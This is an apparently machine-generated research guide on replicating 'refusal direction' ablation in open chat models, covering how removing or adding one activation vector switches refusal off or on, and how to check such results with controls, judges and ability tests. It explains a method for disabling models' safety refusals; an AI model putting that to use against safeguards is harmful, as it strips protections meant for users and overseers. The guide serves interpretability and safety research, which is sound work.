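# Choosing a research project after replicating refusal-direction ablation

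## The refusal direction and what a replication shows

The refusal direction is a direction in the internal activations of a chat model (a language model trained to hold a conversation) that controls whether the model declines a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one in each of 13 open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it.

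The experiment needs no training and only a few hundred prompts, and on a small model it needs very little hardware. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, reproduced it on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Many newcomers to interpretability therefore start with it and then have to choose their next project. A sensible choice depends on what the original paper established, which is narrower than a quick reading of its title suggests.

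### How a chat model processes a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's activation, and passes that list through a stack of layers (18 in the shallowest model that Arditi and colleagues tested, 80 in the deepest). Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. As Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, write it, the activation x at one layer becomes

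x(next layer) = x + a + m

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. The running total is called the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, an experimenter can take one component out of the sum, leave everything else in place and watch how the rest of the computation proceeds.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the dot product of the activation with that vector measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Before 2024, researchers had already used directions to read properties such as truthfulness from a model and to push its behaviour towards them.

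A chat model never receives a bare request. Software wraps the request in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The closing template tokens are identical for every request, so their activations can differ between two prompts only because attention has carried over information from earlier text. The model produces the first word of its reply from the activation at the last of these tokens, the prompt-end position. If refusal is already determined by then, that activation should contain some trace of it.

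Refusal comes mostly from safety training. A newly pre-trained model only continues text. Developers then train it further on example conversations, including harmful requests answered with refusals, and often on human or automated judgements about which of two replies is better. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) list other requests that models decline: those that are incomplete, those beyond the model's abilities and those that treat it as a person with a body. The 2024 experiment concerned only harmful requests.

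### Extracting one vector

Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from published safety datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. For each class they used 128 prompts for training and 32 for validation. They ran a model on the training prompts and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every template token after the request. For each combination of layer and token, they computed the difference in means, which is the average activation over the harmful prompts minus the average over the harmless prompts.

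Averaging over 128 prompts tends to remove differences between individual prompts, such as whether one is about chemistry or email, as long as those differences occur about equally in both sets. Systematic differences between the sets remain. These include harmfulness, the model's tendency to refuse, and potentially any habit of phrasing that separates the harmful datasets from Alpaca.

The result is a large number of candidate vectors. Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers and five closing template tokens, yields 160 of them. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues tried each candidate on the validation prompts and took three measurements:

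- how far refusal fell on harmful prompts when they ablated the candidate, judged by the probability of the tokens with which that model usually opens a refusal;
- whether refusal rose on harmless prompts when they added the candidate;
- how much ablation disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

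They kept the candidate whose ablation lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it induced refusal, the divergence stayed below 0.1, and the candidate did not come from the last fifth of the layers. They excluded those layers because a vector close to the output may only represent the word "I" or "Sorry", and deleting it would block the usual opening of a refusal without affecting whatever led to the refusal. In Llama-3 8B, the chosen candidate came from layer 12, at the token that closes the user's turn. In most of the other models, it came from the prompt-end position.

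Arditi and colleagues chose the vector because it changes whether the model refuses, and no step in their procedure checks what the vector encodes.

### Removing the direction and adding it

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x its component along the direction r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Here r has length one. In a two-dimensional example with x = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the component of x along r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Multiplying r by 2.6 gives (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting that from x leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08). x′ has no component along r, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, and its component at right angles to r is the same as that of x.

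Arditi and colleagues applied this ablation at every layer and every token. With a single ablation at layer 12, a later layer could write the component back into the residual stream.

Activation addition is simpler:

x′ = x + r

In this formula, r is the difference in means at its original length, not the unit vector. In the two-dimensional case, r could be (3, 4), which points the same way as (0.6, 0.8) but is five units long. Adding it would change x to (6, 5) and raise its component along the direction from 2.6 to 7.6. Roughly, the addition moves a harmless prompt's activation by the average distance between harmless and harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues added r at all token positions, but only at the layer they had extracted it from.

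One could also try to suppress refusal by subtracting the vector, but in the example that would turn a component of 2.6 into −2.4, a value the model may rarely or never produce by itself. Ablation sets the component to exactly zero in every activation, whatever its starting value. Arditi gave a related reason in an online discussion of the work: some features seem to be binary, and for those it makes sense to add a vector to turn the feature on and to ablate it to turn the feature off. A permanent edit to the model's weights can also produce exactly the same effect as ablation, so the finding applies to the security of any model whose weights are public.

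### What the 2024 experiments found

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). Their developers had used different kinds of safety training, so the result is less likely to depend on one company's method.

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and scored the replies in two ways. Keyword scoring counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A separate classifier judged whether the reply was unsafe, because a reply can omit these phrases and still contain nothing harmful. Refusal fell steeply across all the models. In Llama-3 8B, the keyword refusal rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01. They tested addition on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca,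 which the models normally answer. With the vector added, the models refused most of them.

An intervention that badly damaged the model would also stop it refusing, so tests of general ability are important here. Arditi and colleagues ran the weight-edited models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Scores changed little, and for all models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B they stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original models' scores.

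Unlike scores on the other benchmarks, accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell consistently after the edit. Arditi and colleagues point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. This is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it. The drop is at least a reason to doubt that the vector affects only refusal.

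The basic effect has held up on newer and smaller models. Siu and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each of Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 (24B), all released after the original study, and suppressed refusal even though they ablated the direction at only one layer. Leung both reduced and increased refusal on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

### How the project began

The method was something of a fallback, because Arditi and Obeso were first looking for a circuit, meaning the specific components that turn a harmful request into a refusal. They began in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which gives newcomers a mentor and a research project. Their first write-up, *Refusal mechanisms*, appeared in December 2023 and dealt with Llama-2 7B Chat. They ran the model on 16 requests to make something dangerous and 16 otherwise identical requests to make something innocent,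 such as a pie. Then they copied activations from the dangerous requests into the runs on innocent ones, a technique called activation patching. Six attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) mattered most. When they patched in those six and doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused to explain how to make a pie.

Arditi reported in a comment that the reverse experiment failed. Neither ablating the six heads on a harmful prompt nor replacing their outputs with harmless ones stopped the model from refusing. The heads could trigger refusal, but the model could also refuse without them, so other pathways had to exist. The averaged signal from those heads worked much better. Adding it to the residual stream induced refusal, and subtracting it suppressed refusal. The team had gained little insight from the circuit but a great deal of control from the direction,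 and they built the 2024 paper on the direction, with further work in MATS, another mentored research programme in AI safety.

### Why control does not settle meaning

Suppose that a model's middle layers compute whether a request is harmful, and its later layers use the result to decide whether to refuse. Deleting either the harmfulness variable or the refusal variable would stop refusals, and adding either would produce them, so ablation and addition can't show which one the vector represents. The training prompts don't distinguish them either, because the models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. The vector could also be a mixture of both.

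The pie example shows how easy it is to read too much into the model's output. The patched model called the pie a harmful or illegal item, and *Refusal mechanisms* took this as a sign that the intervention had changed the model's perception of harm but not its understanding of the task. That may be right, but a model pushed straight into refusing would probably produce the same text, because it learned stock refusals that mention harm and illegality in training.

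Arditi and colleagues found that their ablated model could still write standard refusal sentences when asked to, so ablation does not work only by blocking certain phrases. The vector has its effect somewhere before the choice of words, and both readings remain possible.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of this gap. It relies on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, intervention and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. If an activation predicts refusal, that is association, and it supports the claim that one can decode refusal from that layer. Changing the activation and seeing refusal change is intervention. This supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions,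 but not that the vector is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak prompt.

Joshi and colleagues also list the 2024 paper among works that use causal language for evidence that is only associational. This criticism fits the paper poorly, because ablation and addition are interventions. Their general discussion of steering is a better criticism. In their terms, a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal is a control handle. It may combine several concepts, other vectors may work too, and it may work through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation never uses. To argue that the model uses the vector to represent refusal, one would want evidence that it transfers to different data, acts specifically on refusal and fits in with the rest of the model's computation.

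*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a simple mathematical reason why a steering vector may not be unique. For small interventions, adding a vector v changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of each score's sensitivity to each activation coordinate. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and observing the output cannot distinguish them. In tests on two models and five traits, including politeness and sentiment, adding random vectors perpendicular to v made almost no difference. In one case, two sentiment vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1), yet the resulting texts scored about the same.

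This has limited bearing on refusal, which Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test. Two opposed vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect. Their argument covers adding a vector but not ablating it, and ablation removes a different component for v than for v + v₀. Their work still supports the general warning that a behavioural effect does not by itself determine what the vector behind it means.

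A replication has the same limit. Leung writes that "Sufficiency is not representation" and claims only that a single difference-in-means vector is enough to increase or decrease refusal on the one model where the test worked. That claim is about as strong as the evidence supports. Repeating the procedure on another model adds evidence that such a vector exists there, but even ten more successful repetitions would add little evidence about what the vector represents.

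### What the authors left open

Arditi and colleagues write that the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's function, and that the vector might represent harm or danger, or might have no straightforward interpretation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break activations into more interpretable features, and found separate sets of features for harm and for refusal in two chat models.

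They also say that their extraction procedure relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal. They present the paper as proof that a suitable direction exists, not as a study of how best to find one. A better method might find a cleaner vector, or more than one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work that used gradient-based optimisation instead of averaging and found cones of directions that can control refusal. Joad and colleagues found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused.

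Another gap is how the model computes the direction from the text of a request. Ablation shows that the direction exists and that refusal depends on it, but, as Siu and colleagues note, it does not identify which components write the direction into the residual stream. The project began with this circuit question, but the 2024 paper bypassed it.

The study tested thirteen open models of up to 72B parameters, so its findings may not hold for larger, proprietary or later models. Arditi and colleagues also concede that no single metric captures whether an edited chat model is still coherent, so they used several. Their analysis of adversarial suffixes, machine-optimised strings that make refusal less likely when appended to a request, covers only one model and one suffix.

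## Checks a replication must pass before it is extended

Most follow-up projects compare refusal rates, such as those after ablating one direction or two, in English or another language, or before and after further training. A fault in the measurement often affects the two rates by different amounts, and the resulting difference can be mistaken for a finding. It makes sense to test the replication first, starting with the checks that can show within an afternoon that a project won't work.

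Leung's June 2026 reproduction is a useful case because one of its two models failed the first check. Leung set the success criteria in code before running any model. Ablation had to lower refusal on harmful prompts by at least 0.5 from the baseline, and by at least 0.25 more than a random direction did. Addition had to raise refusal on harmless prompts by the same two margins. The margins were wide because the scoring was crude and only looked for a refusal phrase at the start of each reply.

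### Enough refusal at baseline

Leung began with Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Across two seeds, it refused only about 40% of held-out prompts from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. This was below the 50% minimum Leung had set in advance, so Leung recorded the model as untestable and moved on to another. The minimum makes sense because the rule required ablation to lower the refusal rate by 50 percentage points, and removing every refusal from this model would have lowered it by only about 40. The procedure therefore could not show whether Gemma 3 1B has a refusal direction.

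Before giving up on a model, a learner should check that the prompts use its chat template, since a missing template can also lower refusal. The learner can also filter the prompts used to fit the direction. In July 2026, a participant in a project course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, reproduced the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitted the direction only on harmful prompts that the model refused, 297 out of 550 candidates. That is reasonable for fitting, because harmful prompts that the model answers blur the contrast. Filtering the test prompts the same way would force the baseline refusal rate to 100% and hide how often the model refuses.

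A replication must also report how many prompts its baseline rate is based on. Vauban's *Arditi Refusal Direction Lite Reproduction*, a calibration run for a software package, steered Qwen2.5-0.5B on four prompts. The refusal rate rose from 0.25 to 0.50, which is one additional refusal. Vauban presents the run only as a check of its software.

### Held-out prompts

A replication needs separate sets of prompts for fitting a direction, choosing its layer and measuring its effect. Leung fitted candidates on a training set, chose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct because it gave the largest change on a validation set, and measured refusal on a third set. Measuring the effect on the validation set instead would overstate it on average, because the best of many candidates usually scores highest partly by chance.

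The size of this problem depends on what one measures. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj selected the layer and strength on one set of questions, then froze them and tested on another. The size of the behavioural effects carried over very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. A strong effect like refusal will probably hold on new prompts too, but checking takes almost no effort.

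Leung's test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, so a direction that partly tracked AdvBench's style of phrasing would still pass the test. The BlueDot participant did somewhat better by testing on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, but both projects took all their harmless prompts from Alpaca. A stricter test would draw both harmful and harmless prompts from datasets not used in training.

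### A random direction for comparison

Large changes to a model's activations disrupt its behaviour whatever their direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several open chat models. The vectors were 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation at the layer where they were added. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. The version presented at the ICLR conference gives a lower range of 1% to 13%. Garbled text does not explain the result, because the judge model was told to count incoherent replies as safe, and human readers agreed with its verdict on 94 of 100 replies it had marked as harmful.

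Even at the lower range, a modest fall in refusal after an intervention may have nothing to do with the direction chosen. Leung therefore ran every test a second time with a random vector of the same length as the fitted one. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused every harmful test prompt at baseline and, by keyword scoring, 16% of the harmless ones. With the interventions, the refusal rates were:

| Test | Fitted direction | Random direction |
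|---|---|---|
| Ablation, harmful prompts, first seed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ablation, harmful prompts, second seed | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Addition, harmless prompts, first seed | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Addition, harmless prompts, second seed | 0.94 | 0.19 |

In the first run, refusal with ablation was 1.00 lower than in both the baseline and the control. With addition, it was 0.68 higher than in the baseline and 0.75 higher than in the control. All four differences exceed the margins.

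The random-vector control is fair for addition, because both vectors move the activation by the same distance. For ablation, it is much weaker than it looks, because ablation depends only on the vector's direction and matching its length makes no difference. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any given vector. If d is 4,096, that is 1/64, so ablating a random direction removes a component about 1.6% as long as the activation. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may account for a far larger share. Leung concludes that the control rules out the explanation that any large perturbation would have the same effect. That conclusion is too strong for ablation, since the random ablation was a tiny perturbation and was very unlikely to give any result other than 1.00.

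*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own control. The researchers removed a set of directions from a model during training to prevent broad misbehaviour, and removing a random set of equal size had almost no effect. But the chosen directions carried much more of the activation than the random ones, so the control could not show whether the effect was specific to those directions or would also come from removing others that the model measurably uses.

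A better control for ablation is another direction that the model uses heavily. A learner could take the difference in mean activations on prompts about two harmless topics, such as cooking and programming, and check that it carries a similar share of the activation as the refusal direction does. Random mixtures of the directions along which activations vary most would also work.

The choice of control can greatly affect how strong a result looks. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen3-14B. Vectors of equal length can have very different effects, so the study scaled every comparison vector to disturb the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The fitted vector moved the behaviour score by 4.23. Of 320 fully random directions, 95% moved it by less than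 2.35. For random directions within the eight main directions of variation, that threshold rose to 3.84, which reduced the fitted vector's margin from 1.88 to 0.39.

Luo and colleagues also built a third set of controls the same way as the fitted vector, except that they first randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference. Four of these 320 controls had a larger effect than the fitted vector, and the comparison narrowly missed its preset significance threshold. However, all four had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with the fitted vector. When the individual differences mostly lie along one line, random signs shorten their average but leave it near that line, and rescaling restores the length. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels in a refusal experiment could cause the same problem. A learner who does this should report how closely each control vector aligns with the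 fitted one.

A single random vector is a small sample to compare with the fitted one. If none of 20 random vectors has as large an effect as the fitted vector, the fitted vector ranks first of 21, which would happen slightly less than 5% of the time if it were no different from the others. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, found no clear effect from random directions but based this on a single generation run. In a refusal project on a small model, 20 runs with short replies take little compute.

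### A second seed

With a second seed, Leung drew new instructions from the datasets and refitted the direction. This led to the same layer and the same pattern, so the first result did not depend on a lucky split. The two seeds also give a rough idea of the noise. Refusal after ablation was 0.00 in one run and 0.12 in the other, with no change in method. A drop from 0.12 to 0.00 after extending the method would therefore not by itself be evidence of an improvement.

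A write-up should specify what the seed changes. Many replications use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a run on the same prompts gives essentially the same text. The study of misaligned personas ran its random control with three seeds, but these changed only the model's training, so all three runs tested the same random directions.

### A better judge than keywords

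The BlueDot participant scored replies with a list of refusal keywords and counted 15 refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless prompts before any intervention. The participant then read the replies and found no refusals. Some prompts asked the model to classify a news article or sort a list but didn't include the article or the list. The model replied that it couldn't help without the missing text, and "can't" was on the keyword list. After the participant added the refusal direction, 99 replies matched the keywords, and reading them confirmed that all 99 were refusals. The intervention therefore raised refusals from 0 to 99, rather than from 15 to 99 as measured by keywords.

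Leung's baseline of 0.16 on harmless prompts came from the same dataset and similar scoring, so it may contain the same error. Such an error would not undermine Leung's main result, but it would ruin a project on over-refusal, where the whole effect might be 10 or 15 percentage points.

The audit also found that three of the ablated model's replies to harmful prompts had been wrongly counted as refusals. One opened by saying that the importance of proper waste disposal "cannot be overstated", and the participant counted it as compliance with a request about illegal dumping. But a reply that opens this way may go on to recommend lawful disposal, which would be neither a refusal nor harmful help. The corrected refusal count therefore does not show how many of the remaining replies are harmful.

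Keyword lists can overcount or undercount unsafe replies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two scoring methods with the majority vote of three expert annotators. A keyword list agreed with the experts on 62% of replies, while a GPT-4 judge agreed with them on 92%. The keyword list wrongly counted 53.2% of the replies that the experts considered safe as successful jailbreaks, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled under 1% of replies as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, along with most softly worded refusals. The direction of the error depends on the list and on how the model writes, so no standard correction is possible.

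A safety classifier, such as the one the 2024 study used alongside keywords, measures harm, and a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. It can also misjudge broken text. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of the models then answered safety prompts with a single character, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe. An intervention that damages a model could therefore look like one that removes refusal. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their judge to count incoherent replies as safe, but a badly damaged model then appears safe. Putting incoherent replies in a separate category avoids both errors.

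Prompted model judges are more flexible, because the experimenter can define the categories. In the study of reworded prompts, a human annotator and the model judge agreed closely on refusal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 on 185 replies (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Small judges can do far worse. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. On 900 replies from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled none of them compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 that way. The small judge still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the replies, but labelling every reply a refusal would have given 71.6% agreement.

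Most of the missing cases had gone into the evasion category. Bin Safi suggests that small judges base their labels on surface features, such as a fictional setting, rather than on what the reply contains. The prompts in this test were disguised harmful requests, so plain requests should lead to fewer errors. Printing how often a judge used each category takes almost no effort and would have exposed the failure immediately.

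Larger judges also have weaknesses. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which reply was safer by up to 98%, and that larger models were not consistently more robust. Adding a refusal direction is likely to make replies more apologetic, so it could influence the judge as well as the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, argues that the usual validation of judges ignores such changes in style. A learner should therefore check the judge on replies from the original, ablated and steered models.

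The best main measure for most learners is a capable model judge with separate categories for refusal, evasion, harmful compliance and incoherence. They should then read a sample from every category and condition themselves. Borderline cases need a written rule before scoring starts. For example, some responses answer the protective opposite of a request, such as how to keep card data safe. In Bin Safi's data, counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the measured non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. Human labels are imperfect too, since two raters agreed on only 85.0% of one sample and 78.9% of another.

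### A test of general ability

The 2024 study used benchmarks to check that ablation had not simply damaged the models. Adding the refusal vector can also damage a model, and the damaged model can appear to refuse. When the BlueDot participant rescaled the vector to 20 times unit length and added it, the model repeated the word "prohibited" until the end of every reply, whatever the prompt. A keyword check that included that word would have counted every reply as a refusal. With the vector at its original length, the replies stayed coherent.

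Leung reports no test of general ability, so the Qwen result has not yet been shown to pass this check. The random control cannot replace the test, because ablating a fitted direction might damage the model in a way that ablating a random one does not. At a minimum, a learner should read the modified model's answers to ordinary questions and compare its accuracy on a few hundred multiple-choice questions with the original model's.

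Raj's stricter procedure sets a maximum acceptable loss on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and accepts an intervention only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within that limit. On new questions, 37.5% of the selected interventions kept both their behavioural effect and a loss within one percentage point. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some failures at the one-point limit are probably statistical noise, because the confidence interval can be about that wide. Still, finding no damage on the questions used to choose an intervention is poor evidence that the intervention does no damage.

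Interventions that passed the three benchmarks could still reduce other abilities. Raj checked for this with school mathematics and text prediction. For refusal, the drop in TruthfulQA scores in the 2024 paper suggests testing the model on subjects close to those it declines to discuss. An extension that needs a stronger intervention than the original should repeat the ability test at the new strength.

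### Handling prompts, outputs and weights

None of these checks requires new harmful prompts. Public sets such as AdvBench and JailbreakBench are sufficient and make results easier to compare. Inventing more dangerous requests would add risk without improving the measurement.

A replication only needs to publish rates, and the replies can stay private. Leung's public code runs by default on a synthetic model with a direction planted in it, and its optional mode for real models never writes out generated text. Vauban publishes only aggregate figures and omits the prompts. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) includes examples but redacts the potentially harmful parts. It also warns that a direction that improves safety can reduce it when applied with the opposite sign, so defensive projects need the same care.

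Withholding replies makes the scoring harder to check. A learner can make up for much of this by publishing the keyword list or the judge's full instructions, the count in each category, and a label for each prompt, identified by its number in the public benchmark. The replies should stay in restricted storage, and the learner can delete them after the audit.

Learners should not release modified weights. Ablation requires code that intervenes while the model runs, but anyone can download an edited model that refuses less and use it without further work or understanding. Because the method is already public, withholding the weights will not stop a capable person from making their own edited model. But it does not hurt the project either, because other researchers can check the finding from the code, the public prompts and the labels.

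## Does the direction encode harmfulness or the act of refusing?

Models refuse the harmful requests in the standard prompt sets and answer the harmless ones, so the difference in means mixes harmfulness with refusal. Before 2025, researchers often interpreted this mixture as harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) describes this interpretation in earlier work. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) had shown that steering along a refusal direction makes a model refuse more requests, including benign ones, which would be expected whether the direction encodes harmfulness or refusal. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) assumed that activations at the prompt-end position form groups because of the requests' harmfulness. Other researchers then interpreted ablation as making a model treat harmful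 requests as harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmfulness explains the grouping.

### The two-by-two design

To separate the two properties, an experiment needs the missing combinations, which are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues filled all four groups from public datasets:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
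| Harmful request | AdvBench and JailbreakBench | Sorry-Bench, plus the few exceptions in AdvBench and JailbreakBench |
| Harmless request | XSTest | Alpaca and the rest of XSTest |

Sorry-Bench covers 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. XSTest contains harmless questions that use alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

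A simple model shows why four groups are enough. Suppose that an activation is a baseline b, plus a vector H if the request is harmful, plus a vector R if the model is going to refuse. The group means are then:

- refused harmful: b + H + R
- answered harmful: b + H
- refused harmless: b + R
- answered harmless: b

The standard experiment subtracts the mean activation for answered harmless requests from the mean for refused harmful ones, which gives H + R, the harmfulness and refusal components together. Subtracting the refused harmless mean from the refused harmful mean leaves only H, and subtracting the answered harmful mean instead leaves only R. The answered harmful mean minus the answered harmless mean gives a second estimate of H, and the refused harmless mean minus the answered harmless mean gives a second estimate of R. If the two estimates of H point in clearly different directions,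 either the components don't simply add or the groups differ in some third way.

In practice, the prompts being compared nearly always differ in something besides harmfulness and refusal. Harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, and harmless requests that it refuses often contain words like "kill". In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) describes being misled by the second problem. On XSTest, Kwon computed one direction for harmful content and another for refusal, found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in deep layers, and concluded that refusal depended on a feature separate from harm. Kwon later retracted this conclusion because most of the mismatch between harm and refusal in XSTest comes from harmless prompts with alarming words, so the "refusal direction" had partly captured the words.

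The retraction followed a preregistered experiment that varied harm and wording independently, rather than harm and refusal, with 120 public prompts in each of four groups. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of the harmful prompts, with or without trigger words. It refused 59% of the harmless prompts with trigger words and 8% of those without. Trigger words could not raise a refusal rate that was already 100%, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. That model refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Wording has some effect, but harm has a much larger one. A learner who fills the refused-harmless group from XSTest should compare it with XSTest questions that the model answers, since these have the same style and similar vocabulary.

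### Activations at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues worked with Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. They began with an observation about the chat template. When they left out the closing template tokens, so that the prompt stopped at the last token of the request, the models refused fewer of the harmful instructions in AdvBench:

| Model | Refusal with closing tokens | Refusal without them |
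|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

They inferred that a model may not form a refusal signal until it has processed these tokens. The table supports a weaker claim, because even Llama 3 refused most requests without them. Removing the tokens also produces an input unlike those in safety training, and they scored refusals only by matching stock phrases. In one of the paper's example replies, the model turns a request about manipulating people into a tutorial that opens with stage magic.

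The observation led them to compare activations at the instruction-end position, the last token of the request, with those at the prompt-end position. For each position and layer, they averaged the refused harmful requests to get one centre and the answered harmless requests to get another. They then scored any other activation h by

s(h) = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, answered-harmless centre)

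where cos is cosine similarity. An activation with similarities of 0.80 and 0.65 scores +0.15 and so belongs with the refused harmful requests. A negative score would place it with the answered harmless ones.

The two centres differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the test depends on the two mixed groups. If a position mainly encodes harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answers should score above zero and harmless requests that it refuses should score below zero. If it mainly encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed.

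The average scores followed harmfulness at the instruction-end position in all three models. At the prompt-end position, they followed refusal, from early layers onward in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also scored the template tokens in between and two tokens before the end of the request. Only the instruction-end position showed the harmfulness pattern for both mixed groups in every model.

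This contrast between positions is weaker than it looks because the two positions appear to be tested on different prompts. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful requests counted as answered at the instruction-end position are ones the model answers when the closing tokens are missing, and many come from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. At the prompt-end position, the model had to answer under the full template, so Zhao and colleagues used Sorry-Bench. An AdvBench request could lie near the refused-harmful centre only because that centre also comes from AdvBench.

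A second analysis avoids the problem by scoring each request at both positions and averaging over layers. Zhao and colleagues call the two averages the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal, though both only measure similarity. In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones.

Accuracy figures for Latent Guard, a detector that uses the same harmfulness score, extend the comparison to the other two models. Of the harmful requests that the model answered, 93.9% scored as harmful in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Of the harmless requests that the model refused, 0%, 21.5% and 8.4% scored as harmful, respectively. In every model, the score follows harmfulness more closely than refusal. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered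 scored as harmless, so it would be wrong to say that a model generally represents a request as harmful when it answers it.

The final token of the request can also distort the measurement. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction-end position in small models from 75 separate training runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the last token explained 97–99% of the variation in prompts' projections onto this direction, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction that mostly detects closing punctuation could therefore separate most of the harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

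Some signal remained after the researchers removed the differences between last tokens. Prompts still ranked largely the same along the direction in models from different runs, with a mean correlation of 0.74 in most of the training recipes. A learner can avoid most of the problem with last tokens by ending every request with the same punctuation before extracting anything.

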